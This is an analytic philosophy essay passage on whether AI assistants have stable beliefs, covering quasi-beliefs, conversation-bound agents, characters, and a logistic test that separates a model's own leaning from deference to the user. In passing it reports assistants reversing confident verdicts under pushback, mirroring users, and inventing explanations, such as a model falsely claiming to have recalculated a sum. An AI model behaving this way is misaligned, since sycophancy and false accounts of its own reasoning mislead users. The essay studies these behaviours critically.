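In *Position* (2026), Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue that language models should be "reasonably morally inconsistent", whereas the interpretations discussed so far all treat reversal as a shortcoming. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency under each is sometimes both justified and desirable. They hold that consistency should still be the norm, but that a model may depart from it for recognisable moral or contextual reasons if it makes those reasons transparent. They therefore object to benchmarks that count every inconsistency as a fault.

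*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translated models' moral answers into formal logic to search for contradictions between them. One of its cases is a good test of this proposal. A model treated distributing resources equitably as a strict obligation in one answer, but in another it allowed that favouring busy branches might be justified by the greater benefit, although this compromised equal access. The two answers contradict each other because a strict obligation rules out everything incompatible with it.

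However, the change may have been reasonable, because the prompts contained different signals about how much benefit each policy would bring. The model's mistake may have been to call equal distribution a strict obligation. If it had called equal distribution important but open to exceptions when the benefits were very large, it could have given both recommendations without contradiction. Its stable state would then be a way of weighing fairness against benefit, which a test of its verdicts alone would not detect.

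The wound reversal is harder to defend on these grounds, because the user supplied no new consideration. The assistant could supply one itself, such as the chance that the water was dirty. But assistants sometimes invent explanations, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it claimed to have recalculated a sum, so the transparency condition needs a check. If the assistant attributes its new verdict to dirty water, a tester can repeat the objection with a version of the story that says the water was sterile. If the assistant still reverses its verdict, dirty water was not the reason.

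### Chalmers's core of consistency

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we can understand the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether a system truly believes or wants anything. Critics could object that assistants are too unstable to have even quasi-beliefs. Chalmers replies that "a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to get a grip", and that experience with current models suggests such a core exists. He accepts that in some domains models will be too inconsistent to have quasi-beliefs.

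This reply is compatible with much of the sceptic's view. An assistant could have quasi-beliefs about vaccines and how to clean a wound but none about online betting, where it only mirrors the user. The reply also doesn't specify how large the core must be or how far it extends. Consistent answers about the shape of the Earth are evidence of a quasi-belief about the Earth, and may make the assistant easier to interpret in general, but they don't give it a view on betting.

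Quasi-beliefs are also easy to have. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's remark that they are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can be interpreted as believing that a flat has a certain layout. Congdon objects that the term therefore barely distinguishes a modern assistant from ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot. He also argues that telling an assistant to play a villain instantly inverts its quasi-beliefs, and that a state one prompt can invert is better described as a prediction that depends heavily on context.

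The complaint that quasi-beliefs are too easy to have is partly unfair, because Chalmers introduced the term so that people could discuss what a system does without settling whether it really believes anything. A vacuum cleaner's few quasi-beliefs also support far fewer predictions than an assistant's. The villain example is a more serious objection, but it isn't clear that the assistant's quasi-beliefs have been inverted, since it may be like an actor who says villainous things in a role without changing his mind.

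Others would call these states beliefs and desires without the prefix "quasi". In a comment on an article by pauldfr, Goldstein defends a view that he and Harvey Lederman call *objective interpretationism*. He compares mental states to tectonic plates, which we count as real because our best geological theory includes them. On this view, beliefs and desires are real if and only if the best account of how something behaves includes them. If the best theory of an assistant's behaviour includes a belief about wounds, the assistant has that belief, even if there is no corresponding structure inside the network. Grzankowski and colleagues reach a similarly modest conclusion. They argue that, because belief is a relatively undemanding state, people's ordinary practice of ascribing beliefs to these systems gives us some reason to do so, though further evidence could defeat that reason. They recommend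 more caution about consciousness.

### The model, the conversation or the character

Whether an assistant has changed its mind depends on what is supposed to hold the opinion. If it is the model, meaning the trained network, then every conversation gives evidence about the same set of beliefs. Goldstein thinks it is misguided to look for beliefs this way. He, Lederman and Chalmers hold that each conversation involves its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires.

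Chalmers describes these agents as virtual entities tied to conversation-based threads of memory. A company may process consecutive messages in different data centres, but each processing step receives the conversation so far. The thread is the series of steps connected by this shared record.

On this view, each conversation has its own agent, so much of the evidence about instability compares different agents. When Sonnet 5 gave its verdict 21 times in new conversations, 21 agents agreed. If an assistant chooses one gamble in one conversation and puts a higher price on the other gamble in a second conversation, two agents have different preferences and neither is incoherent. The same is true of reworded questions if each wording has its own conversation. The clearest remaining cases of instability are reversals within a conversation, such as those after pushback, because they don't depend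 on comparing different agents.

I doubt that this would reassure a user who wants to know what the assistant thinks. If a view belongs only to one conversation, the user can't use it to predict what the assistant will say tomorrow. The pattern across conversations still matters, because it shows what sort of agent the model usually produces.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anyone persists through a conversation. He compares the conversation to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. Detailed notes may help each new doctor but don't make them all the same person. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a post replying to Birch, points out that the doctors have different brains and histories, whereas each step of a conversation can use the same weights and the same text. It also uses Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which remains one cart although many machines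 around the world maintain it.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, think the states belong to the character. They start from Dennett's idea that mental states are *real patterns*, which exist if ascribing them predicts behaviour more efficiently than a lower-level description does. They argue that characters plausibly have minds if Dennett is right, but don't argue that he is. In their view, a character's mind emerges from the exchange between the user and one or more models, as the user and models keep track of each other, and is not inside the network.

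Keeling and Street argue by ruling out simpler explanations. When two friends play *Dungeons & Dragons* and one plays a queen, we can predict the game at least as well by ascribing desires to the player, who wants to keep the game going and knows how the queen behaves, as by ascribing them to the queen. The queen is therefore not an additional mind. They argue that an assistant character has no comparable player behind it, because the network has no coherent psychology of its own.

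The character is also more than the user's projection, because an assistant's replies correct its users. Two people with the same mistaken expectation would revise it in the same way. In the film *Cast Away*, by contrast, a castaway befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. If a second castaway arrived, the two would have no reason to make the same predictions about Wilson, since nothing the ball did could correct them.

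Debates are an awkward case for this argument. An assistant may support a wealth tax when the user defends it and oppose the tax when the user attacks it. Both users get clear feedback, but they reach opposite conclusions about the assistant's opinion. Keeling and Street could reply that the two conversations produced characters with different views, or that the users would agree if they saw both conversations. But the users might then agree that the assistant sides with its user, which is not an opinion about the tax.

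Keeling and Street also recognise that conversations can change a character. A character that drifts gradually may remain the same character with new views, as a person does over a lifetime. A prompt that suddenly and radically changes its behaviour may replace it with another character. This distinction gives a better way to handle Congdon's villain. If the assistant's tone, goals and opinions all change together, the character may have changed. If one sentence of disagreement reverses only its verdict on the wound, it is natural to say that the same character has reversed its verdict.

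### Three objections

A defender of weak states can always explain an inconsistency by adding another qualification. If an assistant calls an act acceptable in one format and wrong in another, the defender can say it has two fragments of belief, each tied to a format. If the verdict changes again, the defender can add a third. With enough fragments, this account fits any series of answers, even random ones. Dividing the assistant into many characters has the same problem. A fragment or character should therefore explain more than the answer that prompted it. For example, the claim that an assistant judges more harshly when told to act as a judge is reasonable because a tester can check it on hundreds of new stories.

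The second objection is that this reading counts mirroring as belief. Suppose five turns of argument lead an assistant to endorse the wealth tax. If each conversation has its own agent, we could say that this agent now believes in the tax, while the agent in the opposing conversation believes the opposite. That would be too generous if the assistant had only matched its last few sentences to the user's. Keeling and Street concede something similar about a model that is told "You are a pirate" and responds with stock pirate phrases. The instruction and the model's training to predict text may be enough to explain those phrases without assuming that the model has a pirate's beliefs.

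Mirroring could still produce a genuine, short-lived state. To check for one after the debate, a tester could ask the assistant to help plan a city's budget, without mentioning the argument. If the assistant included a wealth tax, dealt with its likely effects and defended it against a new objection, it would be using the view it had endorsed. This would be weak evidence of what the assistant would say in another conversation.

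The third objection is that people have stable views on other subjects. Converse found that Americans' party loyalties were far steadier than their positions on policy. He also found that when people had brought up an issue unprompted, their answers on it were nearly as steady as party loyalty. He estimated that members of Congress would take the same side about 18 times in 20. People who give random answers about housing policy may therefore have firm views about their party, their work or their neighbours.

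Assistants are also stable on some topics, such as common knowledge and well-established science, and some of their moral verdicts stay the same after a change of language. But they can abandon a confident answer within seconds for no stated reason, whereas Converse's respondents had two years between interviews. The objection is strongest against using the human comparison to excuse all instability, and weaker against the more limited claim that assistants have views where their behaviour is steady.

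### Can the view predict better than "it agrees with the user"?

The same test applies to all three objections. A belief or preference ascribed to an assistant should predict behaviour not already used as evidence for it, and do so better than a simpler explanation. The obvious simpler explanation is that the assistant agrees with the user. This test extends Keeling and Street's reasoning about the queen. Ascribing desires to the queen was unnecessary because the player's desires explained the game equally well.

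Conversations in which the user already shares the supposed view are no help, because both explanations predict agreement. The informative cases are those where the user disagrees or gives no hint. An assistant can also have a view and defer to users, so the test should allow for both. One way to do this is to let

P("acceptable") = σ(*v* + *du*)

where σ again turns a number into a probability. Here *u* is +1 if the user thinks the act acceptable, −1 if the user thinks it wrong, and 0 if the user gives no opinion. The number *d* measures deference to the user, and *v* measures the assistant's own leaning.

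| What the user thinks | No leaning (*v* = 0, *d* = 2) | Leaning towards "acceptable" (*v* = 1, *d* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The act was acceptable | 88% "acceptable" | 95% "acceptable" |
| No opinion | 50% "acceptable" | 73% "acceptable" |
| The act was wrong | 12% "acceptable" | 27% "acceptable" |

Both assistants usually side with the user, so in a small test of debates both would seem only to repeat the user's opinion. But the second does have a leaning, which shows when the user gives no opinion and also makes it less likely than the first to call the act wrong.

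Even with a good fit to these answers, *v* might only reflect a habit, such as preferring the word "acceptable". The tester should therefore estimate *v* from one set of conversations and use it to predict different behaviour, such as verdicts on similar stories, answers in another format, or advice to someone with a dirty cut. If including *v* predicts this behaviour better than *d* alone, the tester has some reason to ascribe a view on the topic, and otherwise has none.

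The same method can test claims about context. Suppose a tester thinks an assistant has one view as a judge and another as an adviser. The tester can give each role its own *v*, estimate both from half of the stories, and check whether they predict the assistant's verdicts on the other half better than a single *v* does. Extra fragments that only describe past answers will tend to fail this test, because they don't improve the predictions.

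For many topics, I expect *v* to be useful. A tendency to agree with the user can't explain why an assistant gives the same verdict 21 times before the user has expressed an opinion, or why some assistants keep defending vaccination to users who attack it. But these results mostly concern the same kinds of answers that suggested the view. Few studies have used an assistant's stated opinions to predict its later advice or actions on the same topic, and the studies of effort and betting show that such predictions can fail.
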